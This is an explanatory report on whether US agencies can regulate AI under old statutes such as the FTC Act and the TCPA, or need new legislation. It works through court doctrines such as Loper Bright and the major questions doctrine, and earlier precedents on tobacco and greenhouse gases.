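# Governing AI with Existing Statutes or with New Legislation

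## What does it mean to govern AI with a law written before it?

Governments can address the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) by applying existing statutes, which are laws passed by a legislature, or by passing new ones. In the United States, federal agencies do most of the work of applying existing statutes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone and broadcast services, and several other agencies enforce civil rights law. Congress wrote most of the laws these agencies enforce decades before anyone could buy an AI product.

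How far an old statute reaches depends heavily on the harm. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) forbids calls to a home line "using an artificial or prerecorded voice" without consent, as the law firm HWG (2024) sets out. In February 2024 the FCC concluded that a cloned voice is an artificial one, so the TCPA covers robocalls in which software imitates a real person's voice, and Congress did not have to pass a new law. But no general federal statute requires a developer to test, before releasing a powerful model, whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack.

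Such duties exist only in proposed bills and voluntary commitments. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed that the Energy Department run a testing program for advanced AI, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. At the end of that month, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

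### What an agency can do with a statute

An agency has only the powers a legislature has given it. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that an "organic statute" defines each agency's subject area and grants its legal authority within it. The FCC may therefore have power over AI in telecommunications but not in medicine or lending. Some agencies cannot compel anyone to act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, writes technical standards that companies follow voluntarily.

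The FTC has most of the usual tools, which it describes in a memo on its authority (FTC, 2025). An inquiry usually starts with a civil investigative demand for documents, testimony or written answers. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the commissioners can also order companies to report on their business for a general study, without investigating a particular violation. These demands bind only the company that receives them, and if it refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to compel it.

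When the FTC's commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, they can issue a complaint. If the company contests it, an administrative law judge tries the case, and the company can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court of appeals. If the company settles, it signs a consent order, admitting no liability and giving up judicial review. The commissioners normally take public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. The order binds only that company, which owes a civil penalty each time it violates the order. The FTC can also go straight to court for an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

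If the FTC wins a contested administrative case against one company, it can seek penalties from any other company that knew of the decision and did the same thing anyway. A settlement does not give the FTC this power. AI companies may learn from a series of consent orders what the FTC objects to, but the orders do not bind companies outside those settlements.

The FTC must issue a rule if it wants to bind everyone. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, answers them and issues a final text. Section 18 of the FTC's statute, which gives it general power to make rules about unfair or deceptive practices, sets a more cumbersome process. The commissioners must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", define it specifically, and offer informal hearings with some cross-examination. Once the rule is in force, they can seek penalties from anyone who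 knowingly breaks it, without first winning an order against that company. The prevalence requirement suits AI poorly, because the aim is often to prevent something that has not yet happened.

Declaratory rulings and policy statements are lighter instruments that leave legal duties unchanged. An agency uses a declaratory ruling to state how existing law applies to a particular question. The FCC issued one on cloned voices, and it took effect on the day of its release because the TCPA already bound the callers. Such a ruling depends on the agency's reading of the statute, and judges have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of ambiguous words since the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* deference in 2024. An agency uses a policy statement to say how it intends to read or enforce the law, and the statement binds nobody. Four agencies issued a joint statement on AI in April 2023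 and ended it with a note that it "does not create any new rights or obligations and it is not enforceable".

### Application, reinterpretation and stretching

People who say that an agency should "use existing law" on AI can mean different things. In *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, Wallach (2013) distinguishes three possible diagnoses of a policy failure: the law is adequate but officials are not enforcing it, the law would be adequate if officials read it differently, or no existing law covers the problem and the legislature has to write one. Similar distinctions apply to AI.

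Application means enforcing a statute against conduct it plainly covers, when AI is only the tool used. For example, a lender that turns down an applicant has to give its reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has told lenders that this duty applies whatever technology they use, and that a model too complex or opaque to explain is no defense. The bureau did not claim authority over a new subject by saying this.

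Reinterpretation is an agency's new reading of a statutory term that extends or narrows what the term covers. The cloned-voice ruling is a mild case. Gomez (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, wrote that the FCC "confirms" that the 1991 wording includes voice cloning, which makes the ruling sound like plain application. A decade earlier, Wallach observed that officials who reinterpret a statute tend to present themselves as merely applying it as written. He also conceded that the line between enforcement and interpretation is blurry. A cloned voice fits the word "artificial" so well that "confirms" may well be fair.

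Stretching is a reinterpretation that claims power over a subject the legislature arguably never gave the agency. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their safety tests. His order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry toward national defense. Commerce had mostly used the relevant section for one-time surveys of defense suppliers. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI considered the public arguments against the order legally dubious, but called such an aggressive peacetime use, with reports due indefinitely, "unusual by historical standards". A defender of the order would call it ordinary reinterpretation rather than stretching. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

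Whether an agency is applying an old law or reinterpreting it determines who has to agree. Applying the law takes staff, money and the will to bring cases. A reinterpretation also has to survive in court. Opponents will nearly always say that a new reading stretches the statute and that the agency is going around Congress because the votes aren't there. The second claim is sometimes true.

### What to ask of each statute

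How useful an old law is against a given harm depends on whether it covers the actor and the conduct, whether it lets an agency act before the harm or only afterward, and what remedy it provides.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It is among the broadest American statutes, but the FTC's jurisdiction excludes banks, federal credit unions and common carriers, such as telephone companies when they carry calls. A misleading chatbot may therefore fall under the FTC if a retailer runs it but under another agency if a bank does.

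A practice can be unfair if it "is likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. But it must still find a practice to object to, and companies do not need its permission to release a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, reviews new drugs before they go on sale. Czyz uses this comparison in *Are Existing American Regulators and Laws Enough to Govern AI* to argue that American law mostly responds to AI after it has caused harm.

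The FTC has made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected, a severe remedy for a firm whose product is the algorithm. But it cannot ordinarily fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. It can generally seek penalties only if the company has broken an order or rule, or knew of an earlier contested decision.

### Who thinks existing law is enough

The best-known assertion that old law already covers AI is the April 2023 *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote it for the CFPB, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the FTC. The statement argues that the statutes forbid outcomes such as discrimination in hiring, credit and housing, and apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other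 practices". NBC Bay Area reported that Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, told reporters, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

None of the four agencies was arguing against new legislation. At the same press conference, Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC, said that she did not want the agencies' "pretty robust tools" to undermine the discussion in Congress. WilmerHale's *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* (2023) judged that the statement broke no new ground and read it as a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely soon. In September 2026, by contrast, President Trump argued from much the same premise that Congress should add nothing, writing that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

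In 2020 the first Trump administration told agencies to list the powers they already had to regulate AI, and the Department of Health and Human Services was apparently the only one to answer in detail. Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues compiled their own list in 2024 for two progressive organizations, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact. Their report, *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, makes more than 80 recommendations for the White House and the labor, education, housing and financial regulators. That number should be read with caution, because they did not assess how any proposal would fare in court, and they wrote while the Supreme Court was still deciding whether to abandon *Chevron*. They did not offer the list as a substitute for legislation, which they called "vital", but hoped that a clear view of what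 old statutes can and cannot do would help Congress see what to write.

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technologist, also wanted a survey of existing law, but for a more cautious purpose. In the Mercatus Center's *Before Congress acts on AI, it should fully understand existing legislation*, he argued that legislators who do not know what agencies can already do will create contradictions. In the 1980s, for example, the workplace safety regulator and the FDA issued conflicting rules on the materials in chocolate-making equipment, and officials took five years to sort them out. Legislators can also miss gaps in agencies' authority. Fifty members of Congress believed that the Federal Election Commission could regulate AI in campaigns, and were surprised when it declined to act over doubts about its jurisdiction.

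Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation went further, saying in a statement released by the think tank ITIF that AI needs no new civil rights laws. She worried about uneven enforcement, arguing that agencies will miss the causes of bias if they pursue biased software but leave biased people alone. Banning the algorithms that advise on bail, for example, would not change the fact that getting out of jail depends on having money. Her warning about priorities is fair, but it is an argument against selective enforcement more than against new law.

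### Who thinks only new law will do

People who argue for new law usually start from a different set of harms. LawAI asked whether existing powers could support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced chips and the creation and release of the most capable models. Its short answer was "no". Its survey found partial tools, such as export controls on chips, but its author thought the executive branch should almost never create a licensing program on that scale by itself.

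A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that Congress pass a statute regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law treats banks and insurers, because products change faster than definitions of them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents, so that governments have a framework for producing rules as well as the rules themselves. Czyz notes that one language model may write undisclosed advertising, screen job applicants and draft misleading debt notices, with a different agency responsible for each use and nobody overseeing the model itself.

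Much of this disagreement is about which harms matter most. People worried about biased hiring or fraud can point to laws that prohibit them and agencies that enforce those laws. But Congress has not created a duty to address what a model could do before anyone misuses it, and stronger FTC enforcement would not create one.

### Why agencies adapt old laws anyway

Agencies often have to act before this debate is settled, and *Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) is the standard account of how they do so. Freeman and Spence argue that Congress had grown more polarized than at any time since at least the 1960s, and so was much less likely to update regulatory statutes as technology and markets changed. The agencies that administer those statutes then face problems of "fit" between old law and new conditions. If they do nothing, the public may lose protections that are hard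 to recover, but if they exceed their authority, they confirm the worst fears about an unaccountable bureaucracy.

Freeman and Spence studied environmental and energy regulators and found that they stretch old statutes cautiously. The agencies watch the president, Congress and the courts, often move in small steps, and sometimes read their own powers more narrowly to keep a program workable. Freeman and Spence also think agencies are better placed than courts to update a statute, because Congress chose the agency to administer it. An adaptation that survives in court can be hard to undo, because companies will have arranged their business around it.

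Michael Herz, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, called this a theory of the second-best, which seems right because it justifies agencies by the failure of Congress. Wallach warns that overly extreme reinterpretations threaten to empty the statutory text of meaning and leave the interpreter unconstrained. The larger difficulty for AI is that Freeman and Spence were urging judges to give agencies more leeway, and the Supreme Court has since given them less. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. In *Naïve Administrative Law*, Spence (2022) warned that if the Court fully embraced this doctrine, regulators would probably be powerless to cut the energy sector's greenhouse gas emissions under the statutes they had.

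## How do courts decide whether an agency has read a statute too broadly?

A company that objects to an agency's rule can challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal courts review agencies' actions. The judge must decide what the statute behind the rule means and how much weight to give the agency's interpretation. If the agency claims an unusually large power, the judge may also require clearer statutory language than in an ordinary case. A judge who finds that the agency exceeded its statutory authority sets the rule aside.

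### From Chevron to Loper Bright

Between 1984 and 2024, judges often had to accept an agency's reading of a statute. In *Chevron*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had let states treat all the polluting equipment in an industrial grouping as if it were inside a single bubble, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether this fitted the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Court told judges to ask first whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it had, the judge followed what Congress had said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any "permissible" reading the agency offered, even one the judge would not have chosen. This applied even though the EPA had changed its reading over the years.

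According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), courts justified deferring to agencies on the grounds that Congress leaves ambiguities in statutes for agencies to resolve, and that agencies know more about their subjects than judges do and are politically accountable.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six U.S. Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Family businesses that fish for Atlantic herring had challenged a rule that could make them pay up to $710 a day for observers on their boats. The fisheries statute names three groups of vessels that must bear such costs, but has no similar terms for Atlantic herring boats. A federal appeals court found the statute unclear and deferred to the agency.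 The Supreme Court left the question of who pays for the observers to the lower courts.

Chief Justice Roberts relied on the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". In his view an ambiguous statute still has a best reading, and judges have to find it with the same tools they use when no agency is involved. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought that many regulatory statutes have gaps that no interpretive tool can close. She would rather have an expert agency than a judge make the policy choices needed to fill them.

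The overruling of *Chevron* probably changed practice most in the lower courts, which had kept applying it until then. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2008 study in which agencies won about 76 percent of the cases where the justices applied it, about the same rate as in other cases. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law. In *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025), the Court also held that trial judges in private lawsuits are not bound by the FCC's reading of telephone law.

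Agencies can still persuade courts to accept their readings. Under *Skidmore*, a 1944 case that Roberts quoted with approval, a judge gives an agency's view more or less weight depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. But the judge can reject the view if they find it unconvincing.

Congress can also give an agency discretion. One labor statute exempts certain companions for the elderly "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary", so the Labor Department decides who qualifies for the exemption. Other statutes use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The best reading of such statutes is that Congress left the choice to the agency. The judge then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that grant and made a reasoned decision.

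### Why an old reading persuades more than a new one

Long before *Chevron*, judges gave particular respect to readings that officials adopted around the time a statute passed and then kept. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court revived this practice, quoting its 1878 explanation that the officials were usually "masters of the subject" and had often drafted the law themselves. A reading that the government has followed for decades is also some evidence of what the words originally meant. An agency that announces a new reading of old words lacks this evidence and has to explain why its earlier officials were wrong. It cannot justify the new reading by pointing to a change of president, which may explain a new policy but does not change what Congress enacted.

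Courts can also count an agency's failure to use a power as evidence that it lacks that power. In *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), the FTC tried to use Section 5 of the FTC Act against a candy maker's sales within Illinois. The Supreme Court refused, in part because the FTC had gone a quarter century without claiming authority over local sales. Congress widened the Act's wording in 1975.

An agency regulating AI is in a stronger position in court if it can present its reading of a statute as an old one. When the four agencies wrote in 2023 that civil rights and consumer laws apply to automated systems as they do to anything else, they did not claim that the meaning of those laws had changed. An agency is in a much weaker position if it claims to have found a previously unnoticed power in a statute from 1914 or 1950, even if its policy is sensible.

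### Bump stocks and gun kits

Two firearms cases show how judges look for the best reading of an old definition when they apply it to a new product. The U.S. Supreme Court decided one of them, *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), two weeks before *Loper Bright*. The case concerned bump stocks, accessories that make a semiautomatic rifle fire more like a machine gun. The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a "machinegun" as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". Welty's *Supreme Court: Bump Stocks Are Legal* recounts that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) said more than ten times, under several administrations, that a rifle with a bump stock does not meet this definition. The ATF reversed its position in 2018, after a gunman in Las Vegas used bump stocks in the deadliest mass shooting in American history.

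The Trace (2024) reported that six justices ruled that ATF had exceeded its authority by classifying bump stocks as machine guns. Justice Thomas wrote that a bump stock no more creates a machine gun than "a shooter with a lightning-fast trigger finger does", because the trigger still has to work once for every shot. ATF's change of position didn't help its case, but the Court based its decision on the wording of the definition.

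Nine months later, ATF won *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about kits of gun parts that buyers assemble at home, often without a serial number or a background check. Police sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so or "may readily be converted" to do so. In 2022 ATF issued a rule applying this definition to some kits, and seven justices upheld it.

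Justice Gorsuch, a skeptic of broad agency power, wrote the opinion without deferring to ATF. His example was a kit that someone who had never seen it before built into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. He reasoned that people often use words like "weapon" for unfinished objects whose purpose is clear, and that the Act itself counts starter guns as weapons, though they need some conversion work before they can fire a bullet. ATF had also regulated some unfinished gun frames for decades, and the challengers said they did not object to that.

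The 1934 Act's definition describes a mechanism, and an inventor can get the same effect with a different one. The 1968 Act's definition depends on what an object is for and how easily someone can make it work, so it can cover products that nobody had thought of in 1968. An AI regulator should look for definitions like the one in the 1968 Act.

The way each rule was challenged also mattered. Bump stocks as a class either met the 1934 definition or did not. The kit makers, however, brought a "facial" challenge before ATF had enforced its rule against anyone. Both they and the government framed the dispute as requiring the makers to show that the rule conflicted with the Act on its face, so it was enough for ATF that some kits plainly qualified. The maker of a cruder kit may still win a later case about its own product. An agency with a few clear examples can therefore defeat a facial challenge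 to its rule but lose later cases about products that fit the statute less clearly.

### The major questions doctrine

Courts may reject a grammatically possible reading if it gives the agency a power that Congress would be unlikely to grant in passing. Under the major questions doctrine, the agency must then show "clear congressional authorization". The Supreme Court held that the words "waive or modify" did not authorize the cancellation of $430 billion of student debt, and that a law about "safe and healthful working conditions" did not authorize a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. It also found no clear authorization for the EPA's plan to move power plants away from coal.

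Courts have no formula for deciding when a question is major. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Roberts summarized the warning signs from these cases: the claimed power has vast economic and political effects, no one has used the statute this way in the years it has been law, and the new reading relies on a vague phrase yet would transform what the executive does. He thought the case for caution was even stronger when the Constitution gives the power to Congress, as it does with taxation.

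*Learning Resources* was about the tariffs President Trump had imposed on nearly every trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That 1977 statute lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

All six justices in the majority agreed on an ordinary reading of the text. IEEPA never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not name a statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax, and it conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. Kagan counted 99 possible actions in the key provision, from nine verbs and eleven objects, and found that none of the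 98 besides the disputed power to regulate imports raises revenue.

Roberts added a section on the major questions doctrine, which only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, a point on which the majority opinion also cited *Bunte Brothers*. The government projected that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. Roberts wrote that when Congress does delegate power over tariffs, it names "duties" or a "surcharge" and sets limits, such as a 15 percent cap, a 150-day deadline or a prior investigation. His description is the best recent guide to clear authorization, in which Congress names the tool and usually says how far the agency may go with it. Roberts rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergencies and, where tariffs are concerned, one for foreign affairs.

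### A rule of its own, or just careful reading?

The tariff decision split the justices into three camps, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes, with further divisions within the camps. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), four opinions embrace the major questions doctrine in different ways.

Justice Gorsuch treats the major questions doctrine as a rule that protects Congress's power to make law. Officials who claim an extraordinary power must point to words that clearly grant it. He traces the rule to English law, including a 1786 case in which a cutlers' company seized a member's shoddy forks and lost because Parliament had not expressly given it that power. Justice Barrett thinks judges who apply the doctrine are reading words in context. Because the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, a reasonable reader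 expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself, but less obvious clues than an express grant can show that it delegated one. She warned that a judge who rejects the most natural reading of a statute to keep power with Congress is making policy.

Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, saw no need for the major questions doctrine in the tariff case because the government lost under ordinary statutory interpretation. She has argued that the Court used the doctrine in earlier cases to override broad delegations that Congress intended to make. Gorsuch replied that the contextual clues she relied on, such as whether the claimed power is new and how Congress usually delegates, look much like the doctrine under another name. Kagan denied that she had come to accept it.

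This disagreement matters most when the natural reading of a statute favors the agency but Congress did not state the power explicitly. Gorsuch would probably rule against the agency and Kagan for it, while Barrett would look for more clues about what the statute means. The tariff case does not show that a majority would no longer apply the major questions doctrine to a domestic AI rule. Three of the dissenting justices have joined major-questions decisions before, and Justice Kavanaugh's dissent relied on an exception for foreign affairs. Such an exception might help an agency controlling chip exports, but an agency regulating American developers at home could not expect to benefit from it.

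### A license to train large models

Suppose the FTC issued a rule requiring companies to get a license from the commission before training an AI model above a certain size. It would reason that training such a model without outside checks is an "unfair" practice under Section 5 because the model is likely to cause substantial injury.

Under *Chevron*, the FTC would have had some chance of defending a reading of Section 5 that covers the training of AI models. The section does not address such training, and the word "unfair" is very broad, so a judge who reached *Chevron*'s second step might have called the reading permissible. Even then the outcome would have been doubtful, because in 2000 the Supreme Court refused to let the FDA regulate tobacco under a broadly worded statute.

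After *Loper Bright*, the judge would look for the best reading of the statute. The FTC's strongest argument would be that Congress delegated the decision to it. Section 18 lets the FTC define unfair practices by rule and include requirements meant to prevent them, which sounds like the discretion that Roberts said judges must respect. But the judge has to decide the limits of that discretion. The FTC may define which practices are unfair to consumers, and it is hard to see how training a model, before anyone uses it, is a practice toward consumers. The FTC would also have to show that the practice is prevalent, which could be difficult because only a few companies train the largest models.

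The judge would then compare Section 5 with statutes in which Congress provided for licenses. The Gun Control Act expressly requires firearms dealers to have them, and even IEEPA, which does not authorize tariffs, mentions "licenses." Section 5 does not mention them. It lets the FTC stop unlawful conduct, which is different from deciding who may enter a business.

History would also weaken the FTC's case. Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in 1938, and the commission has never used it to license an industry. The company's lawyers would surely cite *Bunte Brothers*, which would help them because it involved the same agency and section.

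The rule would also trigger the major questions doctrine, because it would let one commission decide whether companies could make investments worth billions of dollars, on a subject that Congress is actively debating. The word "unfair" does not clearly authorize that. Gorsuch would look for an express grant and find none. Barrett would accept subtler clues, but the available ones weigh against the FTC. Kagan might well reach the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, as she did with tariffs. The posture of the case would not help the FTC either. In *VanDerStok*, the agency could point to some kits that the Act plainly covered, but here the objection is to the license itself and applies to every developer.

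The FTC would be making a much narrower claim if it sued a company that gathers information about job applicants, has a language model turn it into scores, and sells the scores to employers. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, it could argue that each score is a "consumer report". Congress defined that term to include "any written, oral, or other communication" of certain personal information that employers use to judge eligibility for a job. Like the definition of a firearm, this one depends on purpose, and it applies regardless of who or what wrote the report. Congress itself also wrote the requirements that follow, such as reasonable procedures for accuracy and a right to dispute errors, so the judge only has to decide whether the product fits the definition.

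The FTC could still lose. For example, the company might not be a consumer reporting agency if it only sold software that employers ran on their own records. But that dispute would be about the facts and the definition of a consumer reporting agency, and the FTC could win it without *Chevron* deference or special permission from Congress.

### Does the doctrine obstruct AI regulation?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, and a co-author called the major questions doctrine a "shark in the water" in Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023). They objected mainly to the uncertainty it creates. The Court says the doctrine is for "extraordinary cases", but in their experience at the FCC, everyone who is about to lose thinks their case is extraordinary. They expected decades of litigation before anyone knew which cases qualified, and thought investors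 would hold back in the meantime, even from companies willing to meet higher standards.

Wheeler and his co-author worried about new law as well as old. Senators Graham and Warren had proposed a 158-page bill to create a commission overseeing digital platforms, and the two men could not say whether the commission's important decisions would survive in court. Both had worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Justice Scalia called a "model of ambiguity", and they recalled that the ambiguity had been essential to getting the votes. Congress may therefore find it hard to solve the problem by writing more precisely. As a way around it, they suggested that governments buy AI only from companies that follow voluntary safety commitments.

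They also feared that a judge might block the FTC from holding companies to those commitments, which seems too pessimistic. Suing a company for breaking a public promise is a familiar use of the law on deception, and a promise being about AI does not make the case a major question. Later evidence is mixed on their charge that the doctrine might be a partisan excuse. In 2023 they could say that the Court had used it only against President Biden's policies. Three conservative justices have since used it against President Trump, although three others declined to.

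In his tariff opinion, Gorsuch answered this kind of criticism by calling the doctrine "pro-Congress" rather than hostile to agencies. He argued that officials have every reason to exploit loose wording in old statutes, and that once a court accepts their reading, Congress will struggle to take the power back because the president who holds it can veto the repeal. He conceded that legislation is slow, but said it forces compromise among elected representatives and that the resulting laws tend to last. On this view, the FTC's hypothetical license is the sort of decision that legislators should have to vote on.

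That is convincing for the license, which no Congress has ever considered under Section 5. It is less convincing when Congress deliberately chose broad words because it could not foresee the problem, as Kagan argues it often does. Barrett asked Gorsuch, if the Constitution lets Congress give away a power, "who are we to get in the way?" Congress also may not make the decision that a court returns to it. If legislators cannot agree, developers face no federal license requirement, which is also a policy that nobody voted for.

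### Broad new statutes face doubts too

A new AI law that only told an agency to "keep AI safe" would still leave the agency's actions open to challenge. A company could argue that Congress had not clearly authorized them. It could also argue that the law violated the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to anyone else. For about a century, the Supreme Court has required only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and few statutes have failed that test.

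The Court kept that test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FCC sets the amount that telephone companies must pay into a fund that supports service for rural and low-income customers, schools and libraries. An advocacy group argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. The justices upheld the scheme by six votes to three, finding that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance about the fund's purpose and how much it could raise. But Kagan's majority opinion also said that an agency needs more guidance when its actions "will affect the entire national economy". Gorsuch quoted that passage in responding to her in *Learning Resources*.

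Gorsuch calls the present test "relatively lax" and would prefer a stricter one. Thomas, in his tariff dissent, would let Congress delegate many powers without limit, but not the power to make rules for taking away life, liberty or property. A law that fined companies for training AI models without a license would probably involve that power, so his permissive view of tariffs would do little to help an AI agency.

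Congress can reduce both risks by writing an AI statute the way it has usually written tariff laws. If it wants licenses, it can use the word "license", define which models need one, state what an applicant has to show and limit what the agency may demand. It can still leave technical choices to the agency, such as updating the size threshold within stated bounds as computers improve. But legislators can disagree about every such detail, which is why Wheeler expected them to leave so much out.

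## What happened when agencies applied old statutes to earlier new problems?

Agencies were applying old statutes to new problems long before AI. Five of the best-known attempts concerned cigarettes, greenhouse gases, internet access, television advertising to children and the theft of customers' data. Courts or Congress fully or partly stopped most of them, and the disputes lasted from two years to more than twenty.

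### Cigarettes

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 gives the FDA power over drugs and medical devices, and its definitions of both include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". In August 1995 the FDA proposed to treat nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. It reasoned that nicotine causes addiction and alters mood, and that manufacturers designed cigarettes to supply an effective dose. Its final rule of August 1996 prohibited sales to anyone under 18 and restricted most print advertising to black-and-white text.

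Tobacco companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that nicotine fitted the definition, but she objected to the consequences. The FDA may leave a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use, and the agency had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so it would have had to ban cigarettes. But Congress had passed six statutes on tobacco and health since 1965, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale.

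The FDA had tried to avoid this problem by arguing that cigarettes were "safe" in the sense that a ban would be worse, since addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal and turn to a black market. O'Connor found this implausible because it meant counting continued smoking as a health benefit.

The FDA's own past statements also weakened its case. Its predecessor announced in 1914 that it had no power over tobacco sold without medical claims, and FDA officials told Congress the same thing for decades. In 1977 Action on Smoking and Health asked the FDA to regulate cigarettes, on many of the grounds that the agency adopted in 1995. The FDA refused and defended its refusal in court. O'Connor accepted that an agency may change its position. But Congress had relied on the FDA's statements when it wrote its tobacco laws, and she concluded that Congress had in effect ratified the old position.

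Congress gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco in June 2009, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The act put tobacco in its own chapter, outside the provisions for drugs and devices, so the FDA no longer had to call cigarettes safe or ban them. It also forbade the FDA to ban all cigarettes or to require that their nicotine be cut to zero, and it ordered the agency to reissue the 1996 rule nearly unchanged. Senator Kennedy, quoted in the FDA's *Regulations Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco* (2010), saw no sense in making the agency repeat a proceeding that had drawn 700,000 comments. The FDA's earlier work therefore had some use, but the reissued rule took effect almost fourteen years after the original.

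The new statute had weaknesses too. Before the reissued rule took effect, a federal judge in Kentucky blocked the black-and-white advertising requirement on free speech grounds. An express grant of power from Congress does not resolve a free speech objection. The statute also covered only products made or derived from tobacco, and some companies switched to synthetic nicotine. Congress closed that gap in 2022, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

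### Greenhouse gases

In 1999 environmental groups petitioned the EPA to limit carbon dioxide and three other greenhouse gases from cars under the Clean Air Act. The Act tells the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new cars that contributes to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". It defines an air pollutant to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air. The EPA refused the petition in 2003, saying that the Act did not authorize it to address climate change and that it would not regulate even if it could.

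In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA, holding that the Clean Air Act let it regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The vote was five to four, as in *Brown & Williamson*. The Act defines air pollutants to include "any" chemical substance emitted into the air, which plainly covers carbon dioxide. The EPA cited *Brown & Williamson* and later laws in which Congress had promoted climate research without ordering emissions cuts. The majority saw no conflict between studying a problem and regulating it. The EPA could also limit emissions from cars without banning cars, and it had no long record of disclaiming the power, since its general counsel had said in 1998 that it could regulate carbon dioxide.

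The Court left the scientific judgment to the EPA. In December 2009 the agency concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" required the EPA to regulate emissions from cars, and the agency set the first standards in 2010.

The EPA had more trouble when it turned to factories and power plants. Some of the Act's permit requirements apply to any source that emits more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those thresholds make sense for soot, but many office and apartment buildings emit that much carbon dioxide, so the EPA raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to as much as 100,000 tons. In *UARG v EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected permit requirements based on greenhouse gases alone and held that an agency cannot rewrite the numbers in a statute. The Court let the EPA limit greenhouse gases from plants that already needed a permit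 for other pollutants, and those plants accounted for most of the emissions at issue.

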